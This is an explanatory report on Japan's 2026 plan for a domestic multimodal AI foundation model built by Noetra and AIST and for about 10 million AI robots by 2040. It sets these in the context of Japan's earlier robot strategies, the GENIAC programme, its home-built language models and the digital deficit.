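# Japan's 2026 plan for a sovereign AI model and 10 million AI robots by 2040

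## What Japan announced in mid-2026

On 30 June 2026, Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, announced that the government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040. He also named the two bodies that will develop a Japanese AI model for such robots: Noetra, a new company led by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute.

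The Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (AI Robotics Strategy, 2026), the text behind the announcement, describes Japan as having an ageing population, too few workers in many trades, and a mixed record in AI and robotics. It says Japanese firms hold about 70% of the market for industrial robots but have lost ground in service robots, such as those used in shops and warehouses. It also says Japan was late to develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The strategy argues that as AI spreads from software to physical machines, skill at making hardware work reliably on site will matter more, and that Japan has that skill.

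Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) made the announcement in a few minutes of a ten-minute press conference, which opened with summer subsidies for electricity bills (*Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2026). Minister Akazawa then said that METI would publish a revised AI Robotics Strategy that day, covering 18 fields of work. A reporter asked whether people might see a purely Japanese model as less competitive than American or Chinese ones. Akazawa did not really answer, but described who would do what and said that developers and users in Japan would get the model and that some of them might use it in business abroad.

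Most readers outside Japan saw the news in a shorter form. AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots*, which CNA (2026) ran on 1 July, covered the model (about $6 billion), the robots and a 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) growth strategy in one short article. These are three separate government decisions, each with its own text, date and funding, though covering them together makes them look like one programme with one budget.

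### The robots, the model and the growth strategy

The 10 million figure comes from the AI Robotics Strategy, which a conference of officials from across the ministries adopted on 26 March and revised on 27 May. The official overview of the March version, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略*, included a sales goal of 20 trillion yen of the world market by 2040 but no number of robots. The May revision added the number, which translates literally as "on the scale of" 10 million units. The strategy's main text does not give a total cost for this. Ministries request the money year by year, and the agenda of a follow-up meeting on 20 August, the Cabinet Secretariat's *第６回 AIロボティクスに関する関係府省庁連絡会議幹事会 議事次第* (2026), includes their requests for fiscal 2027.

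METI awarded 387.3 billion yen to a five-year project under Noetra and AIST to develop the AI model, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The two plan to release a first model as early as fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and an improved one every fiscal year after that. Asia Times describes the 387.3 billion yen as this fiscal year's subsidy and puts the five-year total at about 1 trillion yen, so METI had announced a little under two-fifths of the total on 30 June. AFP's $6 billion is the same five-year total, and the full sum depends on results, according to the media reports AFP cites.

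The model project began separately from the robot strategy, with a call for proposals that NEDO (2026), the agency that runs the competition for METI, opened on 24 March, two days before the ministries adopted the strategy. By 16 July, Noetra had announced the start of full-scale research, with 44 companies and organisations as investors. Honda, one of Noetra's founders, published the announcement as *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

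The growth strategy is by far the largest of the three and the least specific to AI. On 24 June the government projected more than 370 trillion yen of public and private investment in 17 fields by fiscal 2040, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040*. Reuters' *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040* (2026) had reported the figure in dollars on 20 June, citing the Nikkei, a business daily. AFP dates the strategy to May, which is too early for the 370 trillion yen projection, though SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the investment roadmap from a council meeting on 10 March. The strategy document was still unfinished when the reports of 1 July appeared, since the Cabinet Office's overview of 21 July, *日本成長戦略（案）概要*, has the word "draft" in its title.

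Still, AFP had some reason to join them. The robot strategy lists a domestic AI model among its measures, and the growth strategy includes physical AI (AI that works through machines) among its targets for business investment. All of them follow the national AI Basic Plan of 23 December 2025, which called for AI in robots and home-built general-purpose models, according to *１０年後のロボットを取り巻く環境を見据えた求められる北九州ロボットフォーラムの活動内容*, a paper from the city of Kitakyushu's robot centre (北九州市ロボット・DX推進センター).

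| Date | Event | Part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Government adopts the AI Basic Plan | Background to all three |
| 16 January 2026 | Ministries hold their first conference on AI robotics | Robots |
| 10 March | Growth council discusses a draft investment roadmap | Growth strategy |
| 24 March | NEDO opens its call for proposals (to 22 April) | Model |
| 26 March | Ministries adopt the AI Robotics Strategy | Robots |
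| 27 May | Ministries approve the revision with the 10 million target | Robots |
| 24 June | Government projects over 370 trillion yen of investment | Growth strategy |
| 30 June | METI publishes the revised strategy and announces the award to Noetra and AIST | Robots, model |
| 16 July | Noetra announces the start of full-scale research | Model |
| 21 July | Government issues an overview of the draft growth strategy | Growth strategy |

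### What the terms mean

A warehouse worker might tell a robot, out loud, to move the boxes from a truck onto a pallet and to leave out any crushed ones. The robot would have wheels, an arm, a camera and a microphone.

A conventional industrial robot could not act on that order. An engineer teaches it a fixed set of movements in advance, and it repeats them quickly and precisely as long as every box arrives in the same place. The strategy's annex of plans for each field, the Cabinet Secretariat's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), lists current problems in warehouses. Boxes of different shapes cause failed grips and crushed goods. Robots must be taught in detail how to handle each new product, and a change of box size can require a different gripper.

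An AI robot has to turn the spoken order into movement by itself. The strategy divides this work into recognition, planning and action generation. Recognition uses visual, audio and touch data to estimate the situation, such as where the boxes are and which one has a caved-in side. Planning chooses the steps, such as taking the top row first. Action generation turns each step into motions of the wheels and arm. Ordinary control and safety systems run beneath all three stages, and they have to respond in real time and keep the robot from hitting anyone.

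AI that does this is called physical AI. In its slides, the Cabinet Office (2026) defines it as AI that has acquired a body and can move robots and other machines in the real world. It describes a shift from robots memorising actions to robots understanding the world, which is roughly the difference between the conventional robot and the one in the example.

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and use as the base for more specialised models. A multimodal foundation model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video, sound and sensor readings. The warehouse robot needs a multimodal model because it receives the order as sound and the view of the crushed box as an image.

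Noetra's job is to build a large domestic multimodal foundation model. A robot foundation model, which is usually smaller, turns sensing and instructions into movement. Under the strategy, developers are expected to derive robot models from the large domestic one by methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a big one. Meanwhile, a separate body, the AI Robot Association (AIRoA), is already developing a robot foundation model and plans to publish a test version around June 2027, so the first Japanese robot model under the strategy may well not use Noetra's work at all.

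METI's English transcript uses the word "domestic", while AFP's headline and Noetra use "sovereign". Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and keep using without permission from foreign firms or governments. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, gave Asia Times the example of a factory whose production line is run by a foreign AI model and stops when a foreign law changes. NEDO's one-page project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, lists the same concern about supply and two others: Japan pays more and more to foreign providers of digital services, and its manufacturers want to protect the data from their shop floors.

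None of this specifies how much of the chain must be Japanese. A Japanese company's model can still depend on foreign processors, software or researchers. The project already includes foreign researchers, since NEDO's summary describes AIST working with institutions in Japan and abroad.

### Who does what

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi heads the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy and the Council for Japan's Growth Strategy, the two councils that presented the growth strategy's investment figure. The robot strategy and the model are mostly METI's work.

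The robot strategy formally belongs to the whole government. It was adopted by an inter-ministry liaison conference under the Cabinet Secretariat, chaired by Wataru Sakata, an assistant chief cabinet secretary. The members come from the ministries and agencies responsible for places where robots might work, including health, agriculture, construction, policing, firefighting and defence. According to the minutes of the first meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *【議事要旨】第１回 AI ロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026), each ministry was to ask the workplaces it oversees what they needed from robots and what obstacles they faced in using them, while METI, as secretariat, ran the drafting.

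That meeting and the one on 27 May that approved the revision each lasted half an hour, so the substantive work happened outside them. The May minutes, the Cabinet Secretariat's *【議事要旨】第３回 AI ロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026), also show that the members left the final wording to Sakata. This probably explains part of the gap between the revision's official date and its publication on 30 June.

METI funds the model through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that funds research and supervises the projects it selects. The project, which METI calls FRONTia, has two tracks. Noetra runs the development track, which builds the model and supplies it to users, and planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers working on it in fiscal 2026. AIST runs the exploratory track, which looks for new methods that Noetra can adopt.

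The exploratory track and Noetra share some people. According to a workshop report by GENIAC (2026), a METI and NEDO programme that supports Japanese AI developers, the track has five research areas. Two of their directors, Daisuke Okanohara and Yoshihisa Ijiri, also work in Noetra's development strategy office. Two other directors, Shinji Watanabe and Graham Neubig, teach at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Akazawa had said on 30 June that AIST would work with institutions in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, so the plan for a domestic model included foreign help from the start.

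### Humanoids and the $2.3 trillion

Many people probably pictured the 10 million robots as humanoid. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) carried a photograph of a girl holding a humanoid robot's hand, and Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported in a headline that Japan was making humanoid robots its national strategy.

The strategy is about the "multi-purpose robot", by which it means a mobile robot that controls itself and can take on varied tasks, indoors or outdoors, whether it moves on two legs, four legs or wheels. Humanoids are one kind. METI contributed to the confusion between the two. Its slides for an expert panel in January, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), describe the future market as multi-purpose robots "centred on humanoids", with four-legged robots and wheeled bases with arms in a footnote.

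According to the annex, wheeled robots are already spreading in simple settings such as factory floors, while legged robots still have trouble planning a route and walking steadily even there. The work the government wants robots to do before 2030 is mostly inspecting, carrying, cleaning, loading and handling goods, much of which wheeled robots can do. Most of the early robots will therefore probably not have legs.

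The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars or drones. They share much of their technology with the robots it covers, but their markets and rules differ too much for the government to handle them in the same document. AFP's article correctly gives self-driving cars as an example of physical AI, but they do not count towards the 10 million robots.

AFP reported that the $2.3 trillion (370 trillion yen) covers 17 sectors and includes private money. The figure is a projection of what the state and private companies will together invest by fiscal 2040, not a budget or the price of the robots. Ministries calculated it after hearings with major firms and industry groups. Asia Times puts the share for physical AI at 10.5 trillion yen, under 3% of the total. The Prime Minister's Office's *「日本列島を、強く豊かに。」* gives 80 trillion yen, but that figure combines physical AI with semiconductors. Noetra's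 project may receive roughly 1 trillion yen over five years, about 0.3% of the 370 trillion.

The rest is for other products and technologies. The total covers 62, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the 24 June meeting, and the newest addition was a ship for carrying liquefied natural gas.

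## Japan's robot policy from 2015 to 2025

The AI Robotics Strategy is the Japanese government's third plan since 2015 for spreading robots beyond large factories. Companies and agencies ran many trials under the first two plans, from 2015 and 2019, but few of the trials led to robots in everyday use.

### The "robot revolution" of 2015

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made robots part of his growth programme in 2014. In January 2015, his government published a five-year plan, the *New Robot Strategy*, written by the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization. According to the plan, Japan had about 300,000 industrial robots at work in 2012, 23% of the world's total. Most of them were in car, electrical and electronics plants. The government wanted small manufacturers, shops, care homes, farms and building sites to use robots too.

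The government planned robot projects worth 100 billion yen, including private money it hoped to attract. It also set up the Robot Revolution Initiative, backed by about 200 companies and universities, to introduce robot makers to possible users and work on common standards. Ministries would change rules written without robots in mind. For example, the health ministry had added new devices to care insurance only once every three years, but would now consider requests as they came in. The government also planned a test zone in Fukushima and a "Robot Olympics" in 2020.

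The government also set goals for 2020 in each field, listed in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015). Large companies were to use robots for 25% of assembly work and smaller ones for 10%; the rate in car assembly was then about 7%. Service businesses were to use them for about 30% of picking, sorting and checking. The market for care robots was to reach 50 billion yen, and care workers' risk of back pain from lifting people was to fall to zero. Some goals were for activity rather than use, such as 30 examples of good practice with new kinds of robot in manufacturing. The 2026 strategy's review of past plans gives no results for any of these goals.

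The Robot Olympics took place as the World Robot Summit. METI and NEDO held a preliminary summit in Tokyo in October 2018, with 126 teams and about 80,000 visitors, and the main event followed in 2021, a year later than planned.

### The 2.4 trillion yen market

The best-known goal was to raise annual robot sales from 600 billion yen to 2.4 trillion by 2020, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Financial Tribune. An interview in Dentsu-ho, a magazine of the advertising group Dentsu, splits the goal into a doubling in manufacturing and roughly a twentyfold rise in services. 大和総研 (2015), the research arm of the Daiwa securities group, pointed out that the service-robot market would have to grow within five years to twice the size of the existing industrial-robot market. Together, these figures imply that sales of factory robots would rise from about 600 billion yen to 1.2 trillion, and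 sales of service robots from about 60 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Figures from 日本ロボット工業会, the Japan Robot Association, show what happened to the factory half, in billions of yen:

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in Japan | 681 | 912 | 766 |
| Shipments within Japan | 201 | 273 | 208 |
| Exports | 482 | 659 | 573 |

Production in 2020 was about a third of the 2.4 trillion yen goal. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the association mainly counts factory robots and the goal also covered services. But the goal for manufacturing alone was about 1.2 trillion yen, and production fell well short of that even in 2018, the best year. The pandemic does not fully explain the shortfall, since production had already dropped by 15% in 2019. According to the 日本ロボット工業会's *2025年度 事業報告書* (2026), production had recovered to an estimated 945 billion yen by 2025, still below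 the government's goal for 2020.

It is not entirely clear what the goal measured. Hu's *Japan aims at robot market value of JPY2.4 trillion in FY2020* describes it as the value of the domestic market. By that measure the result was far worse, because shipments within Japan grew by less than 4% in five years and came to under a tenth of the target. But the starting figure of 600 billion yen is about three times domestic shipments and fairly close to total production, so production is probably the better comparison.

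### How engineers teach a conventional robot

Robots stayed in large factories partly because of how people programme them. The usual method is teaching playback. To programme an arm to move parts from a tray into a machine, for example, an engineer uses a handheld controller to drive the arm to a point above the tray and stores that position. The engineer then lowers the arm, stores the new position, adds a command to close the gripper, and continues point by point to the machine and back. After setting the speeds and running the sequence slowly to check for collisions, the engineer switches to playback, and the arm repeats the stored movements for as long as the job lasts.

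The stored program contains no information about the part, so factories use jigs to hold every part in the same place and design the whole process around the robot.

A factory has to buy more than the robot. 日本ロボットシステムインテグレータ協会, the trade association for system integrators, tells customers that an industrial robot is useless on its own. Someone has to choose the gripper, work out how parts will reach the arm, add sensors and make the whole system safe. Companies called system integrators do this work.

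All this work costs about the same whether the robot handles a thousand parts or a million. Suppose it comes to 10 million yen. A car plant that makes a million identical parts pays 10 yen for each. A workshop that makes 5,000 parts before changing its product pays 2,000 yen for each, and then has to pay for some of the work again. Noriaki Ando of AIST, who led a NEDO project on the problem from 2017 to 2019, says large companies also tend to have integrators on staff, while smaller ones have to hire them from outside.

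Hotels, shops and care homes are harder still for robots, because people walk around and objects are rarely in the same place. Few makers designed special robots for each of these settings because, according to METI's slides of January 2026, development takes a long time and each design has too few buyers to bring down the price.

### The 2019 plan and "robot-friendly" buildings

According to METI's one-page summary of the second plan, Japan went from 332 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2012 to 308 in 2017, and fell from second to fourth in the world. South Korea, in first place, had 710.

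The Cabinet Office and three ministries convened a panel of experts in May 2019, and by July it had agreed a "plan for promoting social change through robots". The plan set no numerical target for adoption. In its full slides, the panel blamed high prices on building robots to each customer's own specification. When an integrator found a good solution for one customer, business custom made it hard to sell that solution to the customer's competitors. The panel wanted guidelines for contracts that would allow such resale, and suggested requiring companies that took subsidies to share some of their results. It also wanted whole industries to agree on the functions they needed, so that makers could sell one robot to many buyers. For training, it proposed a national skills test and closer work with technical colleges.

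METI also wanted to adapt buildings to robots. In 2019 it set up a task force to promote "robot-friendly" environments in building management, retail, food manufacturing and warehouses. For example, a building owner might install lifts that a delivery robot can call by radio, so the maker doesn't have to design a robot that can press buttons. If enough owners follow the same standard, the maker can sell the same robot to all of them.

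NEDO counted more than 30 public-private development projects between 2015 and April 2023, and concluded that the technology had improved but still did not meet workplaces' needs. One of the projects ran from 2020 to 2024 and aimed to raise the rate of automation by 30% and halve the cost of integration, compared with conventional industrial robots. It cost 2.53 billion yen, less than 1% of METI's 2026 award to Noetra and AIST. Its official targets for industrial robots were prototypes and tests in mock workplaces, so meeting them all would not have put a product on the market.

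In June 2025, shortly before work on the new strategy began, METI's robot policy office still described the same two obstacles for small firms. Makers built hardware and software as a single unit, which made robots hard to adapt, and small firms did not know how to choose or use them. The office planned to address the first problem with an open development environment and the second with regional support networks.

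### The government's own verdict

The government reviewed both plans in the 2026 strategy. It credited them with bringing companies, universities and officials together, and with successful trials of robot-friendly environments. But it concluded that robots had not spread as far as hoped, and gave two reasons. Integrators had not become strong enough in the fields hardest to automate, which also had too few common standards and parts. Demand had also stayed too low for suppliers to maintain steady production.

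The Cabinet Secretariat text acknowledges that the second reason is circular. Makers will not invest in mass production without buyers, but small production runs keep prices too high to attract them. The new strategy therefore plans supply and demand together.

Officials had known about the first reason, the shortage of integrators, for eleven years. The 2015 plan had called for immediate action on both the number and quality of integrators, and the 2019 panel wanted Japan to develop "mega-integrators" that could sell complete systems abroad. Naming the shortage again in a third plan is not much evidence that officials can now fix it.

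An earlier outside assessment, Naoko Mori's *Recent Status on Robot Industry in Japan* (2020), gives more weight to the technology. Mori, writing at a research institute for the machinery industry, found that new robots and trials had become common since about 2018, but that many of the businesses closed within a few years without creating a large market. Mori attributed this partly to people expecting too much. Robots could navigate a building on their own but do very little when they arrived. A care robot could go to someone who had fallen and send back pictures, but it could not help them up. If this is right, many customers had good reason not to buy, and stronger integrators would not have changed their minds.

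### How the service-robot market went to others

Japanese firms developed some of the technology that service robots need early on. In 2004, Fanuc, the largest maker of industrial robots, showed a robot that could work beside people with less risk. But by 2020, Universal Robots, a Danish company founded in 2005, was the leader in small collaborative robots, which work without a safety fence. Mori suggests that success in factories held the Japanese makers back, because everything they knew was based on fixed settings with no people in them.

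Safety rules may also have played a part. According to the minutes of the 2019 panel's last meeting, one speaker complained that Japan either applied safety requirements far too strictly or ignored safety, and that foreign competitors got ahead before new Japanese firms could enter the market.

In 2026, the government explained that few Japanese businesses outside manufacturing had bought robots, so makers had little chance to improve them through use or to mass-produce them cheaply. It also said that Japanese makers, who were used to designing hardware and software together for each purpose, had not adapted well enough as the industry abroad moved towards standard modules that companies can combine for different jobs.

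The January 2026 slides show the result in 2022 sales. Japanese companies had 65.9% of the 0.8 trillion yen world market for industrial robots, but only 11.7% of the 2.8 trillion yen market for service robots. Their share of the two markets combined was roughly a quarter. The service figure includes drones, in which Chinese makers are strong, so Japan's share of the remaining service robots was probably somewhat higher.

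### Half the world's robots, or 70%?

Published figures for Japan's share of industrial robots vary a good deal:

| Year | Japan's share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 90% | Robots sold | 2019 panel |
| 2012 | About 50% | Value of shipments | Headquarters for Japan’s Economic Revitalization |
| 2017 | Just under 60% | Number of robots | 2019 panel |
| 2020 | 47% | Robots made in Japan | EU-Japan Centre's *Robotics* |
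| 2022 | 65.9% | Sales in yen, by nationality of company | METI |
| 2024 | About 70% | Later edition of the 2022 survey | Cabinet Secretariat |

The last two figures in the table come from a different kind of count, so the strong recovery they seem to show after a long fall most likely did not happen.

The usual figure of about half is based on statistics from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and compares the number of robots made in Japan with the number sold worldwide. For 2017, for example, the 2019 panel gave a figure of about 210,000 robots out of 380,000. The panel attributed these robots to Japanese makers, but the number almost exactly matches the robot association's count of shipments from Japan.

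The two higher figures come from surveys for NEDO that compare Japanese companies with foreign ones. These surveys measure sales in yen and group them by the company's nationality. A robot that a Japanese firm builds in China therefore adds to Japan's share in the NEDO surveys, but not in a count of robots made in Japan. Measuring sales in yen also favours companies that sell expensive machines, but this may matter less, since the 2015 plan put Japan's share at only about half by value as well.

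The change from 65.9% to "about 70%" may reflect rounding rather than a rise. METI's January slides already round 65.9% to about 70%, and they state that Japan's share has been falling in recent years.

Between 2012 and 2017, annual sales of Japanese robots in China, by then the largest market, rose from about 15,000 units to 61,000, but Japan's share of that market fell from 65% to 44%.

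## Japan's AI policy and home-built language models, 2023 to 2025

By the early 2020s, Japan had lost ground in service robots and had barely started on large language models. The main obstacle to building them was computing power. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After each round of predictions, software slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, to improve the next round. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months.

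Japan's largest computer for AI in 2023 belonged to AIST and ran at 0.8 exaflops (0.8 billion billion calculations per second), according to slides by 杉之尾, a METI official. In that year's supplementary budget, the government set aside 156.6 billion yen for more computing, including 116.6 billion in subsidies for private companies. The rest was for AIST to enlarge its machine about fivefold. By March 2025, companies had installed about 9.8 exaflops with state help, and METI expected 60 by March 2028, according to its slides *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025).

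The same budget included 29 billion yen for a programme to help developers train models. Most of the home-built models that came before Noetra's project have some connection with that programme.

### What GENIAC pays for

METI and NEDO launched the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. Developers submit plans for models, NEDO chooses the winners, and the state pays part of their computing bill, usually for six months. GENIAC also pays for datasets and holds events where developers can meet each other, investors and possible customers.

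| Round | Period | State's share of costs | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | Fixed grant for small firms, half for large ones | Fees for Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Two thirds for small firms, half for large ones | Computing from any provider, and preparing data |
| 3 | August 2025 to early 2026 | As in round 2 | As in round 2 |
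| 4 | From July 2026 | As in round 2 | As in round 2, plus other costs for small firms |

In its first round, a programme to improve Japan's ability to build AI paid only for computing from two American companies. METI dropped that restriction in the second round.

NEDO chose 53 projects in GENIAC's first three rounds. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced another 16 for the fourth. GENIAC spread fairly small sums over many developers. In June 2026, METI awarded Noetra and AIST more than thirteen times the original 29 billion yen for a single project.

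At first, METI wanted GENIAC to give developers practice at training models, but from the second round it wanted models that people would use. METI's list for that round includes general-purpose models and models for cars, drug development, animation and tourism. In the third round, the online retailer Rakuten won support for a Japanese model with a better memory for long conversations, according to RCR Wireless News' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*. By autumn 2026, METI had renamed this part of GENIAC from "foundation model development" to "domain-specific model development". The developers in the fourth round include Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, the phone company KDDI and the second-hand marketplace Mercari.

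GENIAC branched out into robot models and factory data in May 2026, and it has also become a supplier of datasets to Noetra's project. Under METI's 2026 terms, first published in December 2025, companies that build datasets with GENIAC money may set conditions on who can use them, but must make them available to the winner of the multimodal model project. METI chose Noetra for that project months after writing this rule.

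People who build applications can also win prize money. The Cabinet Office's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要* lists about 780 million yen across its themes, one of which is AI agents that use domestic models to record factory workers' know-how or handle customer support.

It is hard to tell how good the resulting models are. Under the 2026 terms, developers have to share what they learned, for example in blog posts or talks, but can keep the model, its code and its data to themselves. METI's main language-model example in its November 2025 slides was a 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, that did better in Japanese than OpenAI's GPT-4o. That was a respectable result at the time, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. A developer that collects a lot of Japanese text also has an advantage on Japanese tests, and a good score on them doesn't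 show that the model is as good at reasoning or programming.

### The main domestic models

Training a Japanese model from scratch is expensive, but the developer chooses all the training data and owns the result. A much cheaper option is to download a foreign "open-weight" model, whose parameters the maker has published, and continue training it on Japanese text. The new model keeps most of the original's general abilities. The foreign maker can't switch off a downloaded copy, but it sets the licence and can decide not to publish the next version.

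Publicly funded researchers in Japan have trained language models from scratch and adapted American ones. *Japan Tech Leaders Supercharge Sovereign AI With NVIDIA AI Enterprise and Omniverse*, a post by Nvidia's Masataka Osaki, describes an example of each. In late 2024, the National Institute of Informatics was about to release a 13-billion-parameter model from the LLM-jp project, which it had trained from scratch with government support. At about the same time, AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo presented Swallow, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 adapted to Japanese. AIST now runs the exploratory half of the plan for a domestic model.

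NEC and NTT aimed their models at business customers. By late 2024, NEC had built its cotomi model into products for finance, manufacturing, healthcare and local government, and NTT was offering its tsuzumi model for customer service and summarising documents. Osaki's post lists these uses but not sales, and it is promotional, since Nvidia's software runs the models.

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company founded in 2014, makes PLaMo, a model trained on Japanese data. It released PLaMo 3.0 Prime for companies on 22 June 2026, at less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and other English-language competitors, according to Asia Times. The company also designs its own AI processors, and in June it agreed to develop AI for defence and infrastructure with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. PLaMo's low price should attract customers with routine work in Japanese, but it is not evidence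 that the model can do everything the more expensive ones can.

SoftBank develops language models through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions, and had the computing power to do so, having finished installing more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors in July 2025. SB Intuitions' president, Yoshihisa Ijiri, is one of the two AIST research directors who also work in Noetra's strategy office. The other, Daisuke Okanohara, represented Preferred Networks in GENIAC's second round. Noetra, whose founders include NEC and SoftBank, is largely an attempt to get people who had been building separate models to build one together.

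Two former Google researchers and a business executive founded Sakana AI in 2023. Its Fugu service, released on the same day as PLaMo 3.0 Prime, passes a task to several other language models, coordinates their work and combines the results. Sakana AI reported that Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at some planning, coding and testing tasks. American companies have since released newer models. Fugu is much slower than a single model and, by one assessment, up to five times as expensive as Claude Opus 4.8.

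If one provider withdraws its model, Fugu can switch to another. But it would be much less useful if several foreign providers became unavailable at once, because most of its ability comes from other models.

### The digital deficit

Officials first wanted Japanese AI for an economic reason, and later for security as well. Japan pays other countries more for digital services than it earns from them, a gap known in Japan as the "digital deficit". The deficit comes mainly from computer services such as cloud computing, copyright fees such as those for streamed films and music, and professional and management consulting, a category that includes online advertising.

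Japan's digital deficit was 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to Shotaro Kugo of the Institute for International Monetary Affairs, in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (2026). Consulting and advertising accounted for 2.5 trillion yen of this, and communications, computer and information services for 2.4 trillion. Most of the remaining 1.8 trillion or so was for copyright.

Japan's tourism surplus reached a record 6.67 trillion yen in 2025, according to METI's 2026 trade white paper. This roughly covered the country's net payments for digital services. Daisuke 唐鎌 (2025), chief market economist at Mizuho Bank, describes this in *サービス収支赤字10兆円時代の足音* as earning foreign money by physical work and spending it on other countries' brainwork. 唐鎌 also thinks tourism cannot grow much further, because a shrinking population leaves too few people to serve the visitors.

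In its November 2025 slides, METI warned that the deficit could reach about 10 trillion yen by 2030, more than Japan paid for crude oil in 2021. The estimate assumed that the growth of fiscal 2020 to 2023 would continue, but it hasn't so far. The deficit would have to grow by about 8% a year from its 2025 level to reach 10 trillion yen by 2030. Kugo found that Japan's earnings from communications, computer and information services rose to 2.2 trillion yen in 2025, partly because a weak yen makes foreign income look larger.

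The digital deficit is also a limited argument for a domestic AI model. Noetra's model will not replace American video streaming or online advertising. At most it could reduce part of the 2.4 trillion yen for communications and computing, most of which is probably for ordinary software and cloud services today. This may change, since economists at 住友商事グローバルリサーチ (2026), the research company of the Sumitomo trading group, note that generative AI is already changing the makeup of the deficit. But building AI in Japan also requires spending money abroad. Japan's imports of goods for AI investment rose in 2025, according to Kugo, and these count towards the trade deficit instead of the digital one.

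### From saving money to securing supply

Until 2025, METI's AI policy was mainly to look for uses where Japanese companies had good data and to help developers build models for those uses. On this view, it didn't matter much if the best general-purpose models were American, because Japanese companies could add their own data and expertise to them.

METI said in its November 2025 slides that this was no longer enough, because it expected AI to spread through society and AI systems to create and use other AI systems. Japan therefore also needed to be able to build general-purpose models, for national security and to keep innovating. A company can manage for a week without a chatbot, but not without the model that runs its production line, a case that Noetra's president later described.

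The government has also tried a cheaper form of protection, which is to avoid relying on any one model. It designed GENAI, its platform for about 180,000 government employees, so that ministries can choose between models from different suppliers. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, dated 14 July 2026, gives this as an example of "AI sovereignty". The government describes the sovereignty it wants as "open", meaning that Japan would avoid depending too much on any country or company while still working with friendly countries. It is unclear how far Noetra's project can deliver this, since it will depend on Nvidia's processors.

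Switching between suppliers works well against a price rise or one company withdrawing a model, but less well if most of the good models come from the same country and that country restricts them all. A domestic model would then be a useful reserve, even if it were worse than the foreign ones.

### The AI Promotion Act and the Basic Plan

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first general law on AI. Most of its specific duties fall on the government, which must adopt a national AI plan, prepare guidelines and study cases where AI causes harm. The law sets no fines for companies that develop or use AI, and following the guidelines is voluntary.

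On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first plan under the law, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). A headquarters of the prime minister and all other ministers oversees the plan, and the government intends to revise it about once a year. Most of it lists measures and the ministries responsible for each.

The government promised to develop domestic foundation models that reflect Japanese culture and take national security into account, and to collect more good Japanese-language data. For physical AI, it promised research, trials and "public demand" for AI robots, meaning that public bodies would buy some. Jiji Press, in a report that Adnkronos carried as *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), singled out domestic models and physical AI as the tools the government hoped to win with. But the plan set no size, budget or completion date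 for a domestic model, and no target for the number of robots.

The government's safety measures also mostly aimed to build up its own abilities. It promised to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and named Britain's institute, with about 200 people, as its benchmark. In December, the government did not decide who pays when an AI system causes an accident, an important question for robots, but it gave METI the lead in considering a suitable framework.

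The government moved faster on data. In the December plan, it said it would seek a change to the privacy law so that companies could more easily use personal data to develop AI. By July 2026 parliament had passed the change, though the government still had to write the detailed rules. Once the change is in force, companies will be able to share personal data with each other without asking the people concerned, if the data is only for AI development or similar statistical work. The amendment includes penalties for breaking its conditions, so this part of Japan's AI policy will be binding.

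The July plan, which came two weeks after the award to Noetra, is more specific about robots. It includes a multimodal foundation model for physical AI and support for makers of motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries.

### Behind in scale

In its December plan, the government acknowledged that Japan lagged behind major economies and even some smaller ones in AI investment and development, and that the lag was growing every year. In the July plan, it added that the gaps in private investment and in the use of AI had widened by 2025, even though large Japanese companies were adopting AI quickly.

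Japan responded by competing in two areas where it thought scale mattered less. These were physical AI and "vertical AI", which combines data, models and applications for a single industry, such as shipbuilding or materials. Vertical AI gets less attention abroad, but the government expects it to attract 23.1 trillion yen of investment by fiscal 2040, compared with 10.5 trillion for physical AI.

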